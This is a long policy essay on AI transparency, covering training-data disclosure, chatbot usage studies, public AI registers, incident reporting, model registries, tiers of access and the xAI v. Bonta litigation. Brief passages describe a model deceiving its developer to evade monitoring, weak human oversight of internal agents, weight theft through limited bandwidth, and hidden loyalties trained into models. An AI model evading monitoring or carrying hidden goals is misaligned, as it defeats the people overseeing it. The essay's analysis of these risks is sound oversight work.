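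Californians also have a right under privacy law to ask companies what personal information they hold. Researchers at two Californian universities sent such requests to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the replies addressed their questions about training data. The Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that law and technology specialists responded by asking the state's privacy agency to confirm that the right covers AI training.

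### Licensed data, data workers and synthetic data

The Commission requires few details about licensed data because the rights holders have signed the contracts and presumably know about them. That works for a publisher, but the form also covers deals with agencies that license work for many artists. An illustrator who signed with a stock-image agency years ago may not know which AI companies now have her pictures. OpenAI avoided the form's yes-or-no question about licensed data by adding a third box, "Other", and explaining that its partnerships may include rights to show a partner's content to users, access to archives, or both. Readers can't tell from this whether any partner agreed to let OpenAI train on its work.

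Companies sometimes reveal more about their private data in other documents. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's private third-party datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types". Anthropic's *Model training notice* states that third-party datasets may include "physical texts", so some of the company's training data may come from printed material.

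Neither law requires developers to disclose who labelled the data, where they live or what they earned. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation of Kenyan workers whose labelling work was traumatic and insecure, and argue that AI laws should require details about such labour. A 2010 California law provides a precedent, requiring manufacturers and retailers to disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking in their supply chains. OpenAI says that it and its vendors worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office work, but does not disclose their number, countries or pay.

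Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, contradicts itself about human labelling. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that people labelled images and videos for its FLUX 3 model, but later answers "no" to the question about other sources of data, where human labelling belongs. The company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), from two months earlier, mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors".

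Developers that use synthetic data have to name any model on the market that generated it and link to that model's summary if there is one. OpenAI reports making data for Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and third-party models that it doesn't name. Adobe lists Firefly Image Model 5 as a source of synthetic data for Firefly Image Model 5, which must be incomplete unless an earlier version of the model helped to train the final one.

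Synthetic data could make the answer to a membership query misleading. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on images from its FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 models. Suppose one of those older models had learned from our illustrator's drawings and then produced pictures in her style for FLUX 3. The company could truthfully tell her that FLUX 3's dataset contained none of her drawings. She would have to ask about the older models too to find the connection. The AI Accountability Lab couldn't find summaries for four versions of FLUX.2.

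### Publishing the data itself

A few developers make most of these questions unnecessary by publishing their datasets. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does this for its OLMo language models. It also offers a tool called OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Readers can use it to see where a phrase may have come from, although it won't find a source that the model paraphrased.

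Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus only on publicly available data, so outsiders can obtain the same material. They also removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the site opted out. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) links to the team's published lists of blocked domains, where website owners can check whether the developers noticed their opt-out. No summary from a leading commercial developer gives website owners a comparable way to check.

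Even the Apertus team has become less thorough in one respect. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes that the developers declared using crawlers for the newer version but gave no details about them. The older model's summary had no such gap.

Developers have to give up some data to be this open. The Apertus team excluded private archives, licensed collections and every site that had opted out. A company that relies on such material, or on its users' conversations, couldn't publish its dataset without breaking contracts or exposing private information. Publication could also hurt the people it is meant to help. If a developer released a billion scraped images, anyone could download our illustrator's drawings and train another model on them. A search tool that showed only whether an image was in the dataset would let her check for her drawings without making them available to download,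 and a developer could offer one even for data that it can't publish.

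## Showing where and how AI is deployed

Even if our illustrator learned that a model had been trained on her drawings, she wouldn't know who was using it or what they were making. Facts about deployment are scattered: developers know what people ask their chatbots to do, and public bodies know, or ought to know, which of their decisions involve AI. A developer, a customer or a victim may be the first to report a failure. Only a company's own staff can see how it uses a model internally before release.

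### What people use chatbots for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published large studies of their own users' conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A program removed personal details, and a language model then labelled each message according to written instructions, such as whether it was likely to be for paid work. The researchers saw only the labels, not the messages. They printed most of the instructions in an appendix, so outsiders can at least see how the categories are defined.

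By June 2025, people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans. About 73% were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Work messages also more than tripled over that year, from 213 million a day to 716 million. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%.

That last figure shouldn't reassure a legislator worried about lonely teenagers, because Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18. They also left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who weren't logged in and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. Most of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove some of the people policymakers ask about most.

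OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but still omits business accounts and Codex, its coding product, so it probably understates business and technical use. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced the first country-by-country data. Its adoption map shows how each country's rank in messages per person has changed, so a government can see whether its country is overtaking its neighbours but not how much its people use ChatGPT.

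Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. Software groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. In Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Earlier editions each relied on a single week of data. The March edition, for example, used a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land's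 *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic now samples every day, which allowed it to notice that tax questions were eight times as common in mid-April as on an average day in May.

Anthropic also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. But the sample is not representative of workers in general, because only 12% of respondents were women and roughly 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees.

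Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage figures is risky. According to Chatterji and colleagues, programming accounts for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages but 33% of Claude conversations that might involve a job task. These are shares of different things, and the products also attract different users.

### Who chooses the questions

A medical regulator might want to know how often people ask chatbots about drug doses, but it can't learn that from a category called "guidance". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' studies often address questions the companies chose themselves. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups choose their own questions: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights.

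The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved handing Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anthropic's list of outputs couldn't have shown how much was at stake, because a "document" may be a birthday speech or a lease.

The outside researchers had less room for trial and error than Anthropic's own staff, who refine their questions over many weeks. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.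 Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed.

These terms seem fair for a pilot, but Anthropic chose the participants and will decide whether the programme continues. A cheaper and more durable arrangement would have every large developer use its own data to answer a standard list of questions each quarter, with the list set by someone other than the companies. The questions could cover topics such as medicine, law and self-harm, with their wording published and every developer using the same unit of measurement.

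None of this would identify the businesses and public bodies that build on a model. Anthropic's figures for software customers cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude anyone who uses Claude through another company's cloud.

### Registers of government AI

Someone whose benefit payments have been stopped wants to know whether the office responsible used an AI model to do it. National percentages are of little use to her, but several governments now publish registers where she could find out.

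Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each tool that falls within its scope. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a template with two tiers, a plain summary for the public and more detail for experts. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that it did. The promise didn't cover the many public bodies attached to those departments.

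The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models* (2026) counted 161 in December 2026. Departments and other bodies added 100 in 2025 but only 38 in 2026. They may have caught up with their backlog or lost interest once the deadline passed, but outsiders can't tell which without an independent count of the tools in use.

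The number of records is a crude measure. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a search tool for guidance documents alongside tools that assess whether people under supervision are likely to reoffend. A missing record for a risk assessment tool could matter more than fifty missing records for search tools.

The table compares the British register with three others.

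| Register | Main fields | Entries | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Purpose, owner, data, human oversight, risks, appeals | 161 in December 2026 | Departments met their 2025 deadline for tools they had identified; attached bodies had no such deadline |
| US federal inventory | Purpose, output and stage of use; testing, notice and appeals for the riskiest uses | More than 1,700 in December 2024 | A 2023 federal audit found gaps or errors at 15 of 20 agencies |
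| EU database of high-risk systems | Provider, purpose, inputs and basic logic; public bodies add a summary of their rights assessment | Main duties postponed | Too early to measure |
| Amsterdam's algorithm register | Purpose, data, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination | Three at its launch in 2020 | A city initiative, with no national duty behind it |

The EU's database would be the most ambitious because it covers private providers as well as governments. The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's technology laws. It also proposed dropping the registration requirement for systems used in a high-risk area if their provider considers them harmless.

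Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This in effect postpones registration too, since providers can't register a system as high-risk before the rules that define the category apply. But the negotiators kept registration for providers who exempt themselves. Without it, a provider that wrongly declared its system harmless would leave no public trace.

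All these registers have exemptions, often for police and military systems. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets officials withhold information that could harm someone's commercial interests or help people "game" a process. Registers can also meet their requirements and still be hard to use. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that, a year after transparency statements became mandatory in Australia, many departments' statements were hard to find or uninformative.

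*Working in the open*, by Britain's Government Digital Service, describes a March 2026 review of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is a better test than trust, because a reader who learns that a tool makes many mistakes should trust it less.

### A specimen entry for a benefits-fraud model

Suppose that a council uses a model to look for fraud in housing benefit claims. The entry below is invented, as are its figures.

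| Field | Specimen entry | What a claimant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether to suspend payment during an investigation | Identify the decision to challenge |
| Model's part | Scores every claim; an officer reviews the highest scores before suspending payment | Ask for proof that an officer reviewed hers |
| Records used | Rent, declared income, tax records, household size, changes of address | Check these records and correct mistakes |
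| Results last year | 100,000 claims scored; 4,000 flagged; 1,000 overpayments found | Argue that a flag is weak evidence |
| False alarms by group | 600 of 10,000 claims from non-citizens; 2,400 of 90,000 from citizens | Support a discrimination complaint |
| Supplier and version | Company name; version 3.2, in use since 1 March 2026 | Request the right documents |
| Last test and next review | Tested by the council in January 2026; outside review due in January 2027 | Find out whether anyone has checked the model |
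| How to contest | Write within 30 days; a different officer decides; payments continue meanwhile | Appeal without losing her income |

Of the 4,000 claims the model flagged, 3,000 were correct, so a flagged claimant is more likely to be innocent than not. The model wrongly flagged 6% of claims from non-citizens and about 2.7% of claims from citizens. This gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but it gives a lawyer something specific to ask about, unlike a statement that the council takes fairness seriously.

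The council might object that the entry helps fraudsters. It would have a good case for keeping the model's exact weights secret, because a fraudster could use them to adjust a false claim. It would have a much weaker case for withholding the types of records used, because most claimants could guess them, and the error figures would not help a fraudster.

The appeal field is the most useful of the eight, but the claimant can use it only if she knows the entry exists. The council's letter should tell her that the model flagged her claim, link to the entry and list the facts about her that the model used. A register can't publish those facts because they are private. Since 2018, EU law has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, as Hadfield notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026).

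Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. They also cite research on what governments tend to leave obscure, including who controls the data under a supplier's contract and how officials will follow up after launch. A claimant may not care about the contract, but a journalist could use the supplier's name to find the same model in other towns.

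Test results have to affect whether a system is used. In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city had worked hard to remove bias, but it found in the pilot that the model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, so it abandoned the model.

### Incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies largely on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists haven't heard about. Newer rules require developers to report incidents directly to officials.

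| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
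| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No routine publication of incidents |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Developers that have signed the EU code have five days to report the theft of a model's weights. California counts such a theft as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. It does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

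California defines a catastrophe as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A benefits model that wrongly stopped payments to 3,000 households would fall far below this threshold. People harmed in ordinary ways like this depend on registers, appeals and the press.

An annual summary without company names may show that incidents are becoming more common, but it can't help a customer choose a safer supplier. Immediate publication could expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. A rule could instead require the company to publish a short account of the incident once the danger has passed, or after a fixed period, naming the model and describing what the company changed.

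### Models in use before release

SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, but exempts these summaries from public records requests. Companies that follow the EU code send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A company could therefore rely on a powerful model internally for months without the public knowing it existed.

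Developers disclose some information voluntarily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. They also calculate that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. This is one of the most informative figures a developer has published about human oversight, because it suggests that staff can't check most of this work by reading it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

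The headline figures don't show which models the agents ran on or what the agents were allowed to change. In a short public notice, a company could disclose the date it first used a new model internally, whether the model could alter training code or security settings, and how much of the model's work a person or a separate monitoring system checked. This wouldn't reveal how the company built the model.

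### Registering models and agents

Government registers list uses of AI, so the same model may account for hundreds of entries or none. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that governments also register the most advanced models themselves. She points out that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no register specifically for AI, while China has one for algorithms and chatbots.

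*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, describes how a registry would work. Developers would register a model before public deployment, reporting its size, training compute, data sources, hardware, security, test results and monitoring after release. They would then confirm or update the entry twice a year. To limit paperwork, they could keep full entries only for the most capable models in each family. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard, but they could be fined a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register.

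Business customers would do much of the enforcement. Just as employers in many countries must check that a new employee is allowed to work, a company buying an AI service would have to check that the model was registered, and could face a penalty if it didn't. Software might repeat the check each time the customer used the model. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield describes this as an off-switch. It would work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers and much less well for one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

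Hadfield proposes giving the details only to the government, which needs to understand the technology before it can regulate it, and treats public transparency as a separate goal that other laws can pursue. But customers would need to see the model's name and whether its registration was current to do their checks. A government could publish that much with almost no harm to trade secrets. The bigger gap is that a duty that begins at public deployment wouldn't cover unreleased models that a developer's own staff use.

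Hadfield also proposes registering and identifying autonomous agents, AI systems that can act in the economy with little supervision. The law does not yet give these agents duties of their own, so if one signs a bad contract or empties someone's account, the victim needs to find a person or company to sue. Company registers already solve a similar problem. McKernon and colleagues explain that a corporation must name someone authorised to receive legal papers on its behalf.

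AI agents would be harder to list than companies or cars, because a business can start a thousand copies of an agent and delete them within hours. It would probably be more practical to register operators and give each agent a digital credential that identifies its operator, so that a bank or shop could check who was responsible before accepting an order.

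## Deciding who may see what

A shop that takes an order from an AI agent needs to know who operates the agent but doesn't need its code. Most facts about AI are ones that some people need and others could misuse, so a disclosure rule has to settle who sees each item and when.

### Five tiers of access

Each item can go into one of five tiers. Anyone can read a public item straight away. A delayed item becomes public after a fixed period or a particular event, such as the repair of a security flaw. The public sees aggregated items only as totals, which is how the Energy Information Administration plans to publish data centres' electricity use. Restricted items go to a regulator, an auditor or another approved person, and secret items stay inside the company.

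Who should see a piece of information depends on who needs it, whom its release could harm, and whether outsiders can already work it out. A log of every job run on a developer's chips would help an auditor check the company's totals, but hardly anyone else could make sense of it. Publishing the log would give rivals a lot of useful information with little benefit to the public.

It matters who disclosure would harm. A developer can choose to risk its own trade secrets, but it has no right to risk its users' private messages. Harm to a company also tends to fade. A rival could learn a lot from the size of an ongoing training run, but much less a year later, when both companies have newer models, so delaying publication of that figure makes more sense than keeping it secret permanently. But a forecast of a site's water use would be of little use to residents if it were delayed until after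 the council had voted.

Outsiders can already estimate many data centres' power fairly well. An operator that keeps the figure secret is mostly hiding it from neighbours who don't know how to estimate it. Training compute is a harder case because outside estimates are much less reliable. The public would learn much more from the true figure, but competitors would learn more too.

Some items are harmless separately and revealing together. Google raised this objection to publishing a FLOP count. For the open model Apertus, working backwards from the rule-of-thumb total gives:

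Parameters × tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 6 = 1.05 × 10²⁴

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens fits this total, and so does one with 700 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A rival who also knew the number of parameters could find the number of tokens by division. A rule could make the FLOP total public and let only the regulator see the other two numbers, which would address much of Google's objection. Rivals could still narrow down the two numbers, since they know roughly which ratios of tokens to parameters work well.

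### xAI v. Bonta

In the United States, a company can also ask a court to rule that a state cannot require it to publish the information at all. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data law. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to suspend the law during the lawsuit. The company argued that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals don't use, so disclosing details about its datasets would help competitors copy its models. It also said consumers care far more about how well a model performs than about these details.

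xAI's first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the result depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. This helps xAI a little, because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law.

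xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. Courts apply tests of varying strictness to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A more lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but xAI argues that it covers only corrections to misleading advertising.

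Finally, xAI called the law unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail a developer must give.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he let xAI bring the case because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the property claim too abstract. xAI had written about AI developers in general without alleging that its own datasets were unique or distinctively cleaned, and it had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, so a more specific claim might still succeed.

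xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal reasoned that a law making a company address the public directly normally gets strict scrutiny, whereas a duty to report to the government may not. He nevertheless thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because it helps people choose between AI products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He didn't believe that no consumer could make use of the information. There was too little evidence to say whether the law went further than necessary, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing". An injunction requires a likelihood. As for vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without any trouble.

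### How far the power to demand information goes

Bernal drew on the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling on an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report information about their prices. The court treated economic information about particular drugs on sale as commercial speech. The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to reverse this, and xAI has supported them.

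xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that courts developed the weaker tests for businesses that were already advertising or selling something. In xAI's view, a company that has said nothing isn't engaged in commercial speech, so a law that makes it speak should face strict scrutiny. Otherwise, xAI says, a state could justify almost any demand for information by saying that consumers lack it. It could make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' working hours or Rolex explain its prices.

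This worry is reasonable, and at least one judge has raised it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that when the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. But xAI's remedy would affect much more than AI. Sokhansanj points out that the same reasoning could restrict disclosure rules in finance, environmental protection and health, and it might threaten some of the schemes with the best record.

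The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. The Supreme Court could still change the test. In June it asked the federal government for its views on the Oregon case, and Morgan (2026) reads that request as a sign that the justices are thinking of taking the case.

AI developers may have a better property claim than drug manufacturers did. According to xAI's brief, the Ninth Circuit held that manufacturers in a "highly regulated" industry couldn't reasonably expect to keep this information confidential. Few rules of this kind applied to AI when developers collected much of their current data. Their claim will be weaker for future datasets, because developers now know they may have to describe them.

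OpenAI and Anthropic have made xAI's case harder by posting disclosures that name no datasets. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts such general answers, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal any trade secrets. This is also awkward for the state, because the law is easiest to defend when the public learns least from it. A full list of sources would be much more useful to an illustrator checking whether her drawings were used, but it would also give xAI something specific to claim as a trade secret.

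One option is to restrict access to sensitive information. SB 53, California's AI safety law, lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". A training data law could work similarly. Companies would give a regulator the full list of sources and publish a version that marks each redaction and gives the reason for it. They would have to show what harm disclosing each redacted item could do, as Bernal expected of xAI.

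AB 2013 may not cover the details that most need protection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the law doesn't require developers to disclose model weights or source code. As a safety reason for disclosure, the group argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't currently tell whether a developer has done so. But a terrorist could use a public list of the removed documents to find that material. Developers can disclose publicly that they filtered their data, but they should give the list only to a cleared auditor.

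### What the climate ruling adds

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the ruling, in which the court distinguished three kinds of information.

Large companies still have to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these reports as commercial speech and accepted that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate figures and in reducing emissions.

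The court applied strict scrutiny, however, to the requirement to report emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, because those emissions concern other people's conduct. The requirement probably fails that test. Companies would have to collect the figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify forcing them to report. It suggested that companies report voluntarily or that the state estimate the emissions instead.

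The second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, also probably fails. Companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court regarded this as making them express opinions on a contested political subject.

If judges reason about AI in the same way, rules will be safest when they require past facts from a company's own records. A data centre's electricity and water use and the compute used to train a model on sale both fit well. The pay of data labellers who work for a contractor looks more like supply-chain emissions. Risk forecasts and safety cases, which may be what the public most needs to see, could face the same objection as the climate risk reports.

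Bernal called the disclosures required by AB 2013 commercial speech because they help customers choose. That reasoning is harder to apply to an unreleased model that only the company's staff use, because customers can't choose it. A state that wants information about such models may do better to require a report to officials than a public statement.

The climate decision is preliminary, and both sides can present more evidence. The lower court must also decide whether the supply-chain rule can be separated from the rest of the law. If the rule can't be separated, California will probably lose the power to enforce the parts that survived. Legislators writing an AI law should therefore make each duty stand alone, so that a court can strike down one, such as the risk forecast, and leave others, such as the water figures, in force.

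### Addresses, floor plans and weights

Companies also ask for secrecy on security grounds, and some of the danger is real. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, pleaded guilty to trying to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. An undercover FBI employee had given him fake explosives. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain.

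Hiding addresses would do little against attackers like these. A government with military drones has its own intelligence, and a lone attacker can find a large data centre from planning records or news reports, or by driving past it. Satellite pictures already show the buildings, cooling equipment and often the backup generators. A public list could still help an attacker choose between targets, particularly if it ranked sites by importance. But residents need the address to take part in a planning decision, and their need seems to outweigh that small extra risk.

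Data centre floor plans should stay confidential, since councillors don't need to know where the guards stand, which cable would cut off the whole building or where the cameras don't reach. American energy regulators already protect engineering details that could help someone attack a power station or the grid, but not information that merely gives its general location. A data centre rule could copy theirs almost word for word. Fire crews and safety inspectors would see the plans, while the public would see the address, owner, peak demand and water use.

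Theft of model weights is a separate problem, because someone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. A thief working over the internet or with a bribed employee's help doesn't need a street address. A list showing which sites store an unreleased model, how they connect to each other and which security equipment they use would help the thief far more. That information should stay restricted, but publishing an electricity total would not reveal it.

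Information can leak even when access is restricted. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Each additional viewer increases the risk of a leak, so it is safer to let an auditor examine sensitive files on the developer's premises than to send out copies.

### The case for publishing almost everything

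The AI 2040 transparency plan makes the widest proposal, "total research transparency", under which nearly all research at the leading companies, including code and experiments, would be open to the public. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and to verify each other's compliance.

Companies would develop new models in special research data centres, separate from those that answer users' questions. Three databases would hold the information:

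- An opaque internal database would contain the weights, some of the training data and other material that could let someone copy a model. No human could read it directly.
- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People could read it only inside the security boundary.
- A public database would record everything that went in or out. Anyone could ask for an item from the transparent internal database, and the answer would then be free for all to read.

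To stop anyone smuggling out the weights, the research centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, roughly the text of a long novel. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction. The limit isn't enough alone, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes, and a thief who controlled the whole connection could send it out in less than 12 days. If the thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic, it would take more than three years. The protection therefore depends on people checking what leaves, which an open record would make easier.

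Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the research centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models. Safety researchers outside the big companies have no comparable access now.

AI 2040 accepts that rivals and secret projects would learn a great deal. It estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods used to build models, would leak. Under "filtered transparency", where researchers and auditors work inside a guarded boundary and the public gets redacted reports, it expects about 47% to leak, mainly because researchers would go home remembering what they had learned. Cutting the figure to about 14% would require stopping researchers and auditors from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. AI 2040 calls these numbers very rough and says its writers aren't security experts.

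If the estimates are roughly right, closing the files to the public prevents surprisingly few leaks unless the researchers are restricted too. The 20-point gap is also too small to settle the matter, because both estimates are rough guesses.

They mainly argue that bad regulation is a greater danger than leaks. Officials would have to decide which methods and abilities were too dangerous to allow. If the research stayed secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies those officials regulated. With open files, academics and competitors could find mistakes in a safety case, and courts could tell whether a regulator was treating a company unfairly. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods if everyone else got them at once. It would be much harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model, because the training record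 would show it.

However, once thousands of people have copied a training method, nobody can recall it the way a legislature can repeal a bad rule. Better methods are particularly valuable to anyone short of chips. A secret project with few chips might be harmless with today's methods but dangerous with methods ten times as efficient, which it could download from the public database. The plan's chief protection against this is to stop companies from developing many new methods. That requires competent regulators, but the case for openness starts from the fear that regulators will do badly. Public scrutiny might improve regulators over time, but methods would start leaking on the first day.

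AI 2040 raises two further problems with its own proposal. If every result became public, companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them. The leading companies, and much of the US government, would probably also oppose the scheme. A US government that imposed it would also face a much stronger property claim than xAI's, because source code is easy to identify as a trade secret.

Without an agreement to limit development, publishing every method seems likely to do more harm than good. But conflicts of interest are still a reason to publish test results and the evidence behind safety claims, while keeping training methods restricted.

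### Sorting the items

The table applies the three tests to items from all three layers. The delays are judgement calls, and a regulator could reasonably choose longer or shorter ones.

| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final training run | Public at release | It is a past fact about a product, and the total alone doesn't reveal the design |
| Company's compute, divided by purpose | Public after three months | It shows the company's priorities, but current figures could expose its plans |
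| Logs of individual computing jobs | Restricted to auditors | They can confirm the totals, but they also reveal unfinished research |
| Site's address, owner, peak demand and monthly water use | Public from the first permit application | Residents need them before the vote, and outsiders can estimate the power anyway |
| Site's floor plans, security and cable routes | Restricted to inspectors and emergency services | They would help an attacker and wouldn't change anyone's vote |
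| Model weights | Secret, unless the developer chooses to release them | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Public datasets and most-used websites | Public | Rights holders need somewhere to start looking |
| Whether a particular work is in the data | Restricted to the work's owner | The owner needs the answer, and unlimited queries would help competitors map the dataset |
| Prices paid for licensed data | Aggregated | Authors need a benchmark, but each contract is confidential |
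| Dangerous material removed from the data | Public statement; list restricted to cleared auditors | People need to know that the filter exists, but the list could help someone build a weapon |
| Users' conversations | Aggregated | The privacy at stake belongs to the users |
| Error rates of a model used in benefit decisions | Public | Claimants need them to appeal, and they don't help anyone cheat |
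| Account of a serious incident | Regulator at once; public after the repair | Early publication could expose a weakness that others might exploit |
| Powerful model used only inside the company | Short public notice; details restricted to the regulator | The public has no other way to learn of it, but the details could reveal unreleased research |

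## Checking that disclosures are true

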